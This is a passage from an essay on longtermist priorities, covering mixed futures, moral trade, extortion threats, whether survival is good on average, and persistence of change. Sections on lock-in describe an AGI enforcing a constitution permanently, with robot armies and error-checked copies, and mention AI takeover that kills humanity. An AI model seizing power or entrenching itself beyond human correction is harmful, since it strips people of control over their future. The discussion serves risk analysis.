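MacAskill and Assadi think mixed futures are a real possibility, because groups with different values may divide the reachable resources. Nations, religions or ideologies might each take territory in space roughly in proportion to their power when settlement begins, and that division could last if settled star systems are easy to defend. Individuals might also split what they own between their own pleasures, causes that do good and causes that don't.

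Suppose a share s of all resources goes to the best possible use, and the rest yields a thousandth as much value per unit. On a linear view, the future is worth s + 0.001(1 − s). This is 0.001 if nobody chooses the best use, 0.3007 if people with 30% of the resources do, and 0.9001 if people with 90% do. So even when the best use is a thousand times better than everything else, the future can be worth anything from 0.001 to 1.

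The distribution would again have two peaks if s were nearly always close to 0 or 1, for instance because a single power always ended up with everything. Nobody knows how likely that is. But the all-or-nothing view holds only if middling futures are very unlikely, so even a moderate chance of a lasting division among several groups would count against it.

People may also be able to change the share s. With a 90% chance of survival, raising s from 0.30 to 0.31 adds about 0.009 to the expected value of the future, as much as cutting the risk of extinction by three percentage points. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that giving better moral outlooks slightly more representation when settlement begins could produce a small increase of this kind. Such an increase wouldn't count as reducing existential risk, because it doesn't prevent a drastic loss.

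If value has a low ceiling, a small share of resources, used well, might be enough for a near-best future, and dividing the rest among other groups would matter little. This holds only if those groups produce little that is bad.

### What if there are thousands of groups?

One reader of the paper objected that dividing space among a vast number of groups would support the all-or-nothing view, because the groups' successes and failures would average out and nearly every surviving future would have about the same total value. The most important thing would then be to avoid extinction until the division happens.

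The objection works in this invented case. There are 10,000 groups with equal shares, and each independently has a 10% chance of putting its share to the best use. If we ignore the value of everything else, surviving futures are worth 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 10,000), or 0.003. About 95% of them fall between 0.094 and 0.106. If there is also some risk of extinction, the forecast has two sharp peaks, at 0 and 0.10, with almost nothing between them.

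With only ten groups, the standard deviation is 0.095. In about 35% of surviving futures no group uses its share well, in 39% one does, in 19% two do, and in 7% three or more do. Groups with a common history would also tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between any two groups' results is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 0.095 even with 10,000 groups, and adding more hardly reduces it.

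Even if the groups are numerous and independent, the upper peak can move. The 10% might depend on what people believe when settlement begins, how long they have had to think, or what rules every group agrees to before it leaves. Raising it to 11% would move the peak to 0.11. With a 90% chance of survival, that would add 0.009 to the expected value, as much as cutting the risk of extinction by nine percentage points.

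The reader also suspected that the average would be hard to influence. That is plausible once the groups have separated, because winning over one of them adds only 0.0001 to the average. But a single reform could affect all of them before they separate.

### Moral trade

Groups with different values can trade to achieve more than their own shares allow. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about littering. If Bob starts recycling and Annie stops littering in return, both think the world has improved. This is a *moral trade*, an exchange that people make because they think it makes the world better.

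In the cosmic version, most people think a common-sense utopia achieves most of the value a future could have, while a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia and the utilitarians fill all the other accessible galaxies with whatever they think best, so each group gets a near-best future by its own standards.

A small minority could get nearly the whole universe through trade. Suppose the utilitarians own 1% of every galaxy, and the majority mainly wants the Milky Way. The utilitarians could offer their 1% of the Milky Way for the majority's 99% of all the other galaxies. The majority would get more of the galaxy it wants and give up galaxies it has little use for. The utilitarians would give up 1% of one galaxy out of 20 billion, and by their standards the value of the future would rise from 0.01 to almost 1. The majority might insist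 on better terms, but the utilitarians would still get a mostly-great future if they ended up with more than half of the other galaxies.

Trade works well when people want different things. Some groups might want planets like Earth, while others want to preserve the most beautiful regions of space. Some might want resources soon, while others don't mind waiting. Some might accept a distant galaxy despite the risk that aliens have already settled it.

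Groups can also share resources. Hedonists and people who prize wisdom might agree to create beings who are blissful and wise. Suppose two groups each have half the resources, and pooling them gives each group 90% of the value it could get by using all of them alone. Each group would then go from 0.5 to 0.9. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent AI to make such deals easier by finding them, negotiating them with little effort and making contracts that nobody can break.

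Trade helps least when both sides hold linear views and care as much about later times as earlier ones. Each side then wants as many galaxies as possible, doesn't mind where they are, and has one very specific use for them. If two such groups each have half the resources, they both gain from a compromise only if each gets more than half the value it would get from controlling everything. If their ideal uses have little in common, no compromise will come close to that.

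Having similar values can even make a deal harder. If Annie and Bob both care about worship but believe in different gods, nothing they do will count as worshipping both. Either of them could probably make a better deal with Claudia, who mainly cares about the environment.

If the correct view is linear, the value of the future depends mostly on how much that view's supporters control before any trade with rival linear views. People with limited wants need few resources to be satisfied, so the supporters' main competitors are other people with roughly linear wants. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that people with the relevant altruistic preferences are about ten times as common among those with roughly linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 is such an altruist, altruists make up about 1% of people with roughly linear preferences. If everyone with roughly linear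 preferences had equal power and compromise achieved nothing, the future would then be worth about 0.01.

They call this a rough guess, and it could be far too high or too low. Linear wants are rare today but unusually common among altruists, which favours the altruists. But great wealth and long reflection could give many other people linear wants.

The timing of the bargain also matters. People who lack ordinary comforts might sell their claim to distant galaxies for a good house and a long life, but once they have those, they may want the galaxies. Majority rule can also prevent a good outcome, since a majority could ban whatever a minority values most.

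Concentrated power is a further obstacle, because trade can't advance the correct view if none of the people trading hold it. If one person in 1,000 holds it, ten rulers chosen at random have only about a 1% chance of including such a person, while 10,000 people chosen the same way would include about ten.

### Threats

A group that can trade can also extort. In another of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he gives in, he loses resources he would have used well, and if he refuses, she may carry out the threat. Either way, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never existed.

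Suppose people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out threats and put the other 99% to the best use, and that each unit spent on threats produces as much bad as the best use produces good. Let extinction have a value of 0 and a future that puts all resources to the best use have a value of 1. If bads and goods weigh the same, this future is worth 0.98. The threats lower its value by 0.01 through the harm they do and by another 0.01 because those resources could have done good instead. If bads weigh 100 times as much as goods, the future is worth −0.01, slightly worse than extinction.

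The table compares this future with a mixed one, in which only 10% of resources go to the best use, 1% go to threats, and the rest do neither good nor harm.

| Weight of bads relative to goods | 99% used well, 1% on threats | 10% used well, 1% on threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| 100 | −0.01 | −0.90 |

In draft work on moral uncertainty, MacAskill estimates that bads such as suffering should count for roughly 4 to 10 times as much as goods such as happiness. With weights in that range, the good in a superb future easily outweighs the harm from a few threats. A mixed future is much more vulnerable, and with a weight of 10, the harm from the threats cancels out all the good in it.

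A ceiling on value doesn't necessarily help. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if people carry out threats on a small but meaningful scale, a mostly-great future is still likely on a theory that has a ceiling, aggregates goods and bads together, and doesn't weigh bads heavily. If the theory aggregates them separately and has a matching floor, a large civilisation will probably reach both limits, and its future will be worth zero at best. If people can prevent these threats, trade should bring about a mostly-great future on all the theories Moorhouse and MacAskill consider except the linear ones. They conclude that preventing threats is worth a serious effort, even if it requires significant sacrifices.

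It is unclear whether anyone can prevent threats. Jacy Anthis notes in *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (2022) that people might stop threats by committing in advance to ignore them, and that a threat may rarely have to be carried out to work. But a threat that works still takes resources from whoever gives in. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that people with the correct values would be less willing to make threats, so these people could lose most of what they own even if nobody ever carried one out. Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last. They haven't studied the subject closely, and there is little public writing on it, partly because discussing threats may encourage people to make them.

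### Is survival good on average?

The two-humped graph leaves out futures below zero. If these futures are likely enough or bad enough, the average surviving future could be worse than extinction, and preventing extinction would then do harm in expectation.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argued in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018) that survival is probably good on average. They assumed that welfare adds up across individuals and that most of the good or bad in the future lies in scenarios where our descendants settle space.

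They began by imagining today's world spread across the galaxy, and could not tell whether that would be good or bad. Human lives seem good on average, farmed animals' lives seem bad, and wild animals' lives may be bad too. Their model gave a positive answer when they weighted each creature by its number of neurons, and a negative one when they used the square root of that number. The choice matters because small animals are so numerous. Suppose there are 100,000 animals for every human, each with a millionth as many neurons. Together, the animals count for a tenth as much as the human if weighted by neurons, but 100 times as much if weighted by the square root.

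Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue mainly from what future people will want. Our descendants' preferences could be parallel to the ones we would have after careful reflection (they value the same things), orthogonal (they value things we are neutral about), or anti-parallel (they value exactly what we think bad). Brauner and Grosse-Holz think anti-parallel preferences are very unlikely, because preferences can differ from ours in countless ways and only a few of those are exact opposites. So if future people use powerful technology to get what they want, they will probably create more good than bad on purpose.

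This is a good argument against expecting a future run by sadists. It is less reassuring about indifference, which can also do enormous harm. People invented factory farming because they wanted cheap meat, not because they wanted animals to suffer.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept this, and worry about powerless future minds, such as digital workers and the inhabitants of simulations. They reply that even a little benevolence could do a lot of good, because a mind designed to be happy should produce far more welfare from the same resources than a mind designed for work, whose feelings are only a side effect.

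Whether a surviving future has positive or negative total welfare can depend on how digital workers feel when nobody cares about their welfare. For example, suppose people spend 1% of resources on minds designed for happiness, 0.01% on minds designed for misery, and 50% on workers. Suppose also that the happy minds have a welfare of 1 per unit of resources and the miserable ones −1. If the workers' welfare is −0.01 per unit, total welfare is about +0.005. If the workers' welfare is −0.03 per unit, the total is about −0.005. Evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure in animals, but designers of digital minds needn't copy that. Nobody knows what level of welfare a digital mind would have by default.

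A critic of the essay answered that good may be much harder to create than bad. A good future may need many things to go right at once, while intense pain is terrible on its own.

This makes the case for a hard eutopia more worrying. In the model that multiplies five independent factors, the average future contains only 0.031 of the possible good. If it also contained bads equal to 0.01, it would be worth 0.021 if bads and goods weigh the same, but −0.009 if bads weigh four times as much. The 0.01 is invented, but it illustrates how little harm could make survival bad on average if good futures are as rare as that model implies.

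The critic also defended theories on which no amount of happiness can make up for the most intense suffering. On these theories, a vast civilisation with a few people in agony may be worse than an empty universe, however happy everyone else is. These theories seem extreme, but the total view, which adds up everyone's welfare, also has a startling implication. Suppose ten billion people in one world have a welfare of 100 each, while in a second world ten billion people have −100 each and another 21 trillion have 0.1 each. On the total view, the second world is better because its total welfare is higher, even though everyone in the first is extremely happy.

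### What would happen without us?

If humanity went extinct, another species could evolve on Earth and settle space, or aliens could settle the regions we would have reached. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think we should expect to like these other settlers' values less than our descendants' values, so even pessimists about humanity have some reason to prefer that we survive.

The strength of that reason depends on the probability p that others settle the same space if we die out, and on how many times as bad, x, their results would be as ours. If human settlement would be worth −1, survival is the lesser evil only if p times x is greater than 1. If p is 0.25, the others would have to do more than four times as badly as we would. The critic thought it far from clear that they would. Aliens might arrive billions of years later and reach less of the universe, and beings with no interest in what we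 value might also create less of what we dread.

The argument is stronger for AI. An AI that wiped us out would probably settle space in our place, perhaps creating many digital minds as tools without caring how they felt. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore think that even people who are pessimistic about humanity have reason to prevent such a takeover.

Our descendants might also find suffering elsewhere in the universe and relieve it. In a rough estimate, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assumed that future people would spend 40 times as many resources on aims we would share after reflection as on aims directly opposed to them. On that assumption, someone mainly concerned with suffering would expect survival to prevent more of it than it caused. The critic thought the ratio should be at most 10, which would reverse the result.

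Another reason to favour survival is that it keeps our options open. If settling space turns out to be a bad idea, wiser descendants can decide against it, while extinction is final. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider this a weak argument, because people good enough to call off settlement for moral reasons would probably have settled space fairly well anyway. Cruel or indifferent rulers would not call it off. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* makes the same point. Anthis adds that settlement may be impossible to stop, since self-copying probes would be hard to recall once they had spread.

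### The verdicts

Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that efforts to prevent extinction have positive expected value on most views that judge actions by their consequences, partly because these efforts have good side effects. Preventing nuclear war or pandemics also prevents smaller disasters that could leave the survivors with worse values, and it usually requires countries to cooperate. They estimate very roughly that preventing such disasters adds about half as much long-term value as preventing extinction itself. These side effects strengthen the case for many actual projects, but they don't show that survival itself would be good.

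Anthis is more pessimistic. He listed arguments on both sides, scored the strength of each, and combined the scores in several ways, also using other people's estimates. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. He warns against putting much trust in such numbers. The scores are subjective and many of the arguments overlap, so the percentages are better evidence of how uncertain he is than of how the future will go.

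MacAskill gives bads 4 to 10 times the weight of goods but still tends to think, though he says he is far from certain, that capturing more of the possible good matters more than preventing astronomical suffering. He expects people to create bads less often than they miss chances to create goods. He also notes that people who work on such suffering have found it hard to identify anything that reliably reduces it. That difficulty limits what we can do about terrible futures but doesn't make them any less likely.

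### Lives that people could end

One reader of *Beyond Existential Risk* doubted that the future could contain vast numbers of bad lives. Suppose a life has negative value when the person living it would rather die. If future beings can end their own lives, few will go on living lives like that. The reader made an exception for beings created to threaten altruists.

Suicide causes only 1.7% of deaths in the United States, which Brauner and Grosse-Holz count as some evidence that most human lives are worth living. But they add that people can consider their lives worth living when, measured by their welfare, they are not. We evolved a strong fear of death, many religions forbid suicide, and people stay alive to spare their families grief.

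The argument also doesn't cover beings who can't choose to leave. Brauner and Grosse-Holz report that 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms, in conditions that probably make their lives not worth living. A digital worker might have no more choice than these animals if its owner controlled the computer it ran on.

Giving digital workers the power to switch themselves off might not help much either. Suppose an owner runs a million different versions of a worker, and 99% of them choose to stop. The owner can copy the remaining 10,000 until there are a million again. The new workers will want to continue, either because their lives are good or because they have an unusually strong drive to keep going. If we define a bad life as one that the worker wants to end, none of these lives will count as bad, but we still won't know how the workers feel.

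A right to leave would still help protect beings who could understand and use it. But the argument is much weaker as a prediction, because it assumes that the powerful will give this right to everyone who needs it.

### What a negative tail changes

The value of preventing extinction depends on the average value of surviving futures, and terrible futures pull that average down. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of survival. If it survives, its future has an 85% chance of being worth 0.2 and a 15% chance of being worth −0.4. The average surviving future is then worth 0.11, and removing the 10% risk of extinction adds 0.011 to the expected value. If the bad futures are worth −1.2 instead, the average is −0.01, and removing the risk slightly lowers the expected value.

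The effect on the case for improvement is the opposite. Turning half of the bad futures into ones worth nothing adds 0.027 if the bad futures are worth −0.4, and 0.081 if they are worth −1.2. The worse the bad futures are, the more there is to gain by preventing them, although finding a way to prevent them is no easier.

Maxipok doesn't capture the gain from replacing a permanent hell with painless extinction if both count as existential catastrophes, because the probability of an OK outcome would be unchanged.

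Risk aversion can make survival look worse than extinction even when its expected value is positive. One way to model this is to take the value of the worst outcome and add the possible improvement multiplied by the square of its probability. If survival has a 25% chance of leading to a future worth −0.5 and a 75% chance of leading to one worth 0.3, its expected value is 0.1, which is better than extinction at 0. Its risk-averse value is −0.5 + 0.75² × 0.8, or −0.05, which is worse than extinction.

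None of the pessimists discussed here concludes that anyone should try to cause extinction. The critic of Brauner and Grosse-Holz argued that violence would discredit the effort to reduce suffering, that people should cooperate with others whose values differ from theirs, and that a failed attempt could leave the survivors in a worse world. Moral uncertainty and common sense also count heavily against trying. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* likewise rejects increasing the risk of extinction, and recommends putting some effort into improving the future if we survive.

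Some changes that look like improvements are not safe, because helping a harmful civilisation grow increases the harm it does. Preventing threats and protecting minds that can't protect themselves are safer aims, because they would make the future better whether or not its total value is above zero.

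## Can anything short of catastrophe change the far future permanently?

Even if surviving futures range from superb to worse than extinction, preventing extinction could still be the only way to affect the distant future if the effects of every smaller change eventually fade. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls the view that they do fade *persistence scepticism*. On this view, even dictatorships, world wars and revolutions in moral thinking have no permanent effects, and only the end of civilisation does.

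### Why most changes fade

Sceptics can point to many regimes and policies that did not last. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years and that the Aztec empire fell to Spanish invaders and their local allies after about a century. Japan almost completely suppressed guns for a time, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), another of MacAskill's *Better Futures* essays, describes how Mary I burned English Protestants at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, which Elizabeth I outlawed a few years later.

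In 1209, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade in southern France against Catharism, an unorthodox Christian sect. The crusade killed about 200,000 Cathars, and by 1350 the sect had vanished from Europe. This example supports both sides, because the Cathars' values didn't last but the effect of the crusade has lasted for almost 700 years. A sceptic can reply that Europe today would probably be about as good if it still had Cathars, so the effect isn't important.

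A change can also lose its importance without anyone reversing it. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, points out that a change makes a lasting difference only if the world would otherwise have remained without it. If other people would have made the same reform 50 years later, the reformers have added only 50 years of improvement, however long the reform survives. Extinction seems to be an exception because an extinct species doesn't come back.

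A simple calculation shows how strong the sceptic's case is. Suppose a reform makes civilisation 1% better while it lasts and has a 10% chance of ending each century. It lasts ten centuries on average and has a 0.5% chance of lasting 50 centuries. If civilisation continues for a billion years, or ten million centuries, the reform adds about one part in 100 million to the total value of the future. A permanent reform of the same size would add a million times as much.

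But this assumes that the reform's chance of ending never changes. A 1% chance that the reform becomes permanent would by itself add one part in 10,000 to the expected value of the future, about as much as cutting the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point. So sceptics have to be nearly certain that no changes will last, rather than just show that most fade.

### What a sceptic should try to prevent

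*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that persistence scepticism, even if correct, supports maximising the chance that the civilisation humans started survives in some form, which is a narrower rule than maxipok. Many existential catastrophes wouldn't end that civilisation. A sceptic should expect a global dictatorship to fall eventually, for example, and an AI that seized power and killed everyone would probably build a civilisation of its own. A consistent sceptic would therefore have little long-term reason to prevent AI takeover, which Ord's *The Precipice* ranks as the highest priority.

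Sceptics may naturally object that a civilisation run by such an AI would be much worse than ours. MacAskill replies that this is a judgement about the quality of the far future, which sceptics say nobody can predict or influence. If they can make that judgement, it is hard to see why they can't also judge whether the long-term future would go better under American or Chinese dominance. They might answer that all futures run by humans would be fairly similar, but the arguments for a hard eutopia suggest that these futures could differ enormously in value.

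Human extinction might not leave space empty, since others could settle it. If most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If no other species did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe at about 50%. If both chances are one half, another civilisation would use the space in three cases out of four. A sceptic who expects all civilisations to be equally good should therefore value preventing extinction at only a quarter of what it would be worth if extinction were certain to leave space empty.

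### Laws that enforce themselves

The main reply to persistence scepticism is that the causes of past change, such as the deaths of rulers, invasions, rebellions and new technologies, may disappear. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, could remove most of these causes.

MacAskill, following Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, describes how this might work. In his example, one power dominates the world and wants to keep its constitution forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It gives the AGI authority over the police and the army, which consist of robots that obey the constitution and stop anyone from building disloyal ones. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no local disaster can destroy them all. Whenever the working copies have learned so much that their goals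 might have changed, the power loads the original AGI to check them. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant.

Keeping an exact record of the original is relatively easy. If each copy of a digit has an independent 1% chance of being corrupted between checks, a majority vote among three copies gives the wrong digit about once in 3,400 checks, and a vote among nine copies about once in 80 million.

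It is less clear how much difference immortal rulers would make. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. It also cites Anders Sandberg's analysis, which found that the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer without ageing. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons, so a lasting regime would also have to prevent coups, revolts and invasions. AI soldiers that can't change sides would help prevent coups and revolts, and a world government would have no foreign enemies.

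Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They are confident that it could preserve information and suppress opposition. They are less sure that people will learn to give AI systems exactly the intended goals, or that those goals would never drift. They argue that such stability is feasible, but not that anyone will choose it.

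Still, many people would have a motive to choose permanence. The purges of Hitler, Stalin and Pol Pot show how far some rulers will go to eliminate opposition, and a ruler who expected to live for thousands of years would have even more to gain from staying in power. People with better aims might also want permanence, for instance to protect human rights or to ban weapons that could destroy civilisation. Two rival powers could establish it together by building their armies to obey a treaty that neither could break.

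### Stars that nobody can capture

The division of space could also become permanent, even if nobody intends it to, because settled star systems may be easy to defend. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives several reasons why even a much richer attacker might fail. It is hard to hit a particular target from light-years away, and defenders could surround themselves with protective clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted to take.

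Settlers might start claiming stars soon after AGI arrives. Forethought estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the galaxies beyond it. If people auctioned the stars, those who were rich at the time could turn a temporary advantage into a permanent one. Later trade might change who owned what, but the outcome would still depend heavily on how the stars were first divided.

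Earlier advantages for defenders, such as castles and trenches, lasted only until somebody invented a better way to attack. MacAskill replies that this pattern must end once a civilisation has invented everything it ever will. That is plausible, but nobody knows whether attackers or defenders will have the advantage at that point.

Holding territory also doesn't preserve the owner's values. If a group keeps its galaxies for a billion years while its beliefs change at random, it will eventually matter little which group claimed them. The first division of territory has lasting moral importance only if something also stabilises what the owners want. MacAskill suggests this could happen if the owners never die, choose their descendants' preferences, or edit their own minds, as a zealot might to make himself permanently certain of his religion.

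### How ten years could become forever

A regime doesn't need all this technology at the start. In MacAskill's example, the leaders of a new world government can at first secure their power for only ten years. They use those years to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a dictator who stays in power this way long enough for AGI to arrive, then uses it to remain in power indefinitely.

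This process gives reason to doubt that the chance of ending stays fixed over time. Suppose each stage lasts twice as long as the one before, and the regime has a 20% chance of falling during the first stage, which lasts ten years. If the chance of falling halves with every stage, the regime has about a 65% chance of never falling. If it stays at 20% per stage, the regime has about an 11% chance of lasting 10,000 years and a 1% chance of lasting ten million. If it were 20% every decade instead, the regime would have almost no chance of lasting even 1,000 years.

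The early stages are the hardest for the new rulers, because they still depend on human soldiers and officials. Many real dictators have held power for ten years and then lost it. The example shows how a short dictatorship could become permanent if technology arrives in time, but it doesn't show that most would.

### Could a lock hold?

An AGI that enforces a constitution has to keep learning about the world, and what it learns may change how it understands its goals. Suppose the constitution gives every person one vote, and people start making copies of themselves. The original AGI can rule on whether each copy gets a vote, but someone must first explain the new situation to it, and the explanation may influence the ruling.

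Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest briefing many fresh copies of the original, giving each the evidence in a different order, and comparing their answers. If the copies can't agree, the institution could pick a safe option and avoid the question from then on. A very cautious institution might ban philosophy, or stop all technological progress, to prevent difficult questions from coming up. These measures might well work, but an institution that stopped progress too early might not leave the Earth before the Sun makes it uninhabitable. It would also give up any chance of correcting its moral mistakes, so the most durable regimes could be among the worst.

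A lock could also fail by chance. A majority vote among copies corrects errors that strike them independently, but not a flaw they all share. If a lock has a one in a million chance of failing each century, it has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a billion years. It can still matter a great deal, because it lasts about 100 million years on average. That is a tenth of the whole period, so its effects keep about a tenth of the weight they would have if they were permanent.

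A stronger alien civilisation could also end a lock-in, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider this the most likely outside threat. They define lock-in as an event that greatly reduces uncertainty about how some feature of the future will turn out. A regime can therefore change greatly over time and still be shaped by its early effects, as long as its starting point continues to rule out many outcomes that were otherwise possible.

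Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, but he names lock-in as one of the weakest points in his case. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on Cold Takes, he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

### Which way to push

Even if some changes will be permanent, people may be unable to tell which ones, or whether a given change would be for the better. Tarsney thinks this is the most plausible reason to doubt that we can improve the far future. He imagines someone with ordinary human powers who knows the objective chances of every outcome. This person could write a book telling the right people exactly what to do, with enough new theorems and accurate predictions to convince them. They could almost certainly improve the far future, so our main obstacle is ignorance.

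The evidence on forecasting is discouraging. In Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting, experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out, though Tarsney notes it stayed significantly above chance. Tarsney knows of no data set of forecasts looking more than a century ahead. If societies are as sensitive to small disturbances as the weather is, better forecasting methods may not help much.

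MacAskill accepts that an early event must have lasting effects and also predictably change the expected value of the future. His mechanisms support persistence better than predictability. For example, he suggests that the American founders may turn out to have shaped the far future, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds liberal values into the institutions that follow. But nobody in 1787 could have predicted that. He also expects the spread in possible values of the future to shrink by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than extinction or AI takeover. Even if he is right, events could determine much of the future's value without anyone being able to steer them.

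In some cases it is fairly clear which outcome would be better. People who seize power over the whole world are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, so preventing a global dictatorship probably improves the future. It is much harder to know which rule for dividing galaxies would have the best results in a million years.

Weak knowledge can still be useful. Suppose an attempt to improve a lock-in has a 51% chance of permanently raising the value of the future by 0.01 and a 49% chance of permanently lowering it by the same amount. The expected gain is 0.0002, twice the limit at which the strict version of maxipok fails. If the odds are even, the expected gain is zero.

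### Survival has the same problem

Preventing a catastrophe also has little lasting value if another one soon follows. The philosopher David Thorstad shows this in *High risk, low reward*, using a simple model from Ord. In it, every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. Multiplying each century's value by the chance of reaching its end, then adding up the results, gives v(1 − r)/r.

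Suppose we cut this century's risk, r, by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged. Our chance of getting through the century rises by f times r. Getting through is worth v/r, which is the value of this century plus the expected value of those that follow. The r cancels, so the gain is f times v.

| Risk per century | Expected value of the future | Value of halving this century's risk |
|---|---|---|
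| 20% | 4v | 0.5v |
| 2% | 49v | 0.5v |
| 0.1% | 999v | 0.5v |

In this model, removing all of this century's risk is worth exactly one more century, however high the risk is. A higher risk means there is more to remove, but it shortens the expected future by the same factor. If value grows over time, survival is worth more, but high risk still limits the gain. For example, if each century's value grows with the square of its number, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 50,000v when the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 4.5v when it is 20%.

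Estimates of the value of reducing a risk depend on how long the reduction lasts and how much other extinction risk remains. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated that spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% would, on their most favourable figures, cost about 12.5 cents per year of life saved. In a 2023 working paper, Thorstad added a total extinction risk of 20% per century, and the cost rose to about $50. If the spending reduces biological risk only in the present century, the cost is about $250.

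People who think extinction is likely and overwhelmingly important to prevent can reply that we live in a *time of perils*, a dangerous period that will soon be followed by a safe one. The next table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20% per century during the time of perils and much lower afterwards.

| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
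|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

Survival therefore has enormous value only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares this to a person who faces a 20% chance of death each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to put great effort into surviving. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and should try to enjoy the time left.

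Thorstad doubts that the danger will end so easily. New technology created most of the present risk, and future technology will be more powerful. Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Thorstad notes in a 2022 working paper that Ord puts the natural risk this century at only about 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risks. Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI could end the danger, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every risk.

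Tarsney reaches a less pessimistic result with a model in which later events can cancel the benefit of surviving now. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation we saved, or another civilisation might have replaced ours if we had died out. He compares spending $1 million on reducing existential risk with spending it on public health, which would add about 10,000 years of healthy life. On his cautious assumptions, reducing existential risk does more good if people settle space and the chance of a cancelling event is below about 1 in 7,400 a year. If people never leave the solar system, the chance must be below about 1 in 80 million a year. A constant 20% risk per century is about 1 in 450 a year, which is too high in either case.

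Tarsney chose figures unfavourable to existential risk reduction. He assumed that $1 million would raise the chance of survival by only two in 100 trillion, while one estimate he cites implies an effect five million times larger. Uncertainty about the annual chance also strengthens the case for reducing existential risk, because even a small probability that civilisation becomes extremely safe adds a great deal of expected value. But the case may then rest on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, which some people refuse to rely on.

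Background risk reduces the value of survival and of permanent improvement to a similar degree, because it shortens the future that either would benefit. In Thorstad's simple model, where v is the value of one century and the risk of catastrophe is 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 0.05v, and making every century 1% better is worth 0.04v. With a 2% risk, the figures are 0.5v and 0.49v.

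Persistence sceptics can give survival enormous value only if the risk of extinction stays very low for thousands of centuries. If wise institutions or a single world authority keep it low, then institutions can last, contrary to the sceptics' view, and other features of society might last too. The sceptics' best reply is that safety will come from many independent settlements spread across the stars, so that no single disaster could destroy them all. Civilisation could then survive while its values and governments kept changing. But distance wouldn't protect the settlements from a danger that can travel between stars, such as a hostile AI that can build spacecraft.

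## If the assumption fails, does improving the future matter more than securing survival?

If surviving futures differ widely in value and people alive now could permanently improve some of them, improving the future matters as well as survival, but survival could still deserve most of the effort. The choice between the two aims depends on how much value each could add, how many people already work on it, and how much another worker or another million dollars would achieve.

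### Survival times flourishing

MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell built a simple model for this comparison in Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), the last part of the *Better Futures* series. They look only at value after 2100, where longtermists expect nearly all of it to lie. Civilisation either survives this century or doesn't, so the expected value of that future is

P(survive) × E(value if we survive) + P(fail) × E(value if we fail)

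Failing to survive leaves a future worth about 0, so the second product disappears.

A civilisation that gets through this century could still die out in the next, and would then achieve almost none of the value that a billion years might hold. The remaining product therefore becomes the chance of surviving this century, times the chance of surviving the later ones, times the expected value of a future that survives them all. MacAskill and Trammell assume that nothing we do affects the middle factor. A constant that multiplies every option doesn't change which option is best, so they drop it. What remains is

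expected value ≈ S × F

where S is the chance of surviving this century and F is the expected value of a surviving future, on the scale from 0 to 1. If S is 80% and F is 10%, the future is worth 0.08.

In their model, MacAskill and Trammell count us as failing to survive if something this century locks in a future worth between −0.001 and 0.001. If only a future worth exactly 0 counted as failure, almost nothing would qualify, since even a world run by a hostile AI would probably have some slight value, good or bad. Nearly all current work on existential risk would then count as work on flourishing.

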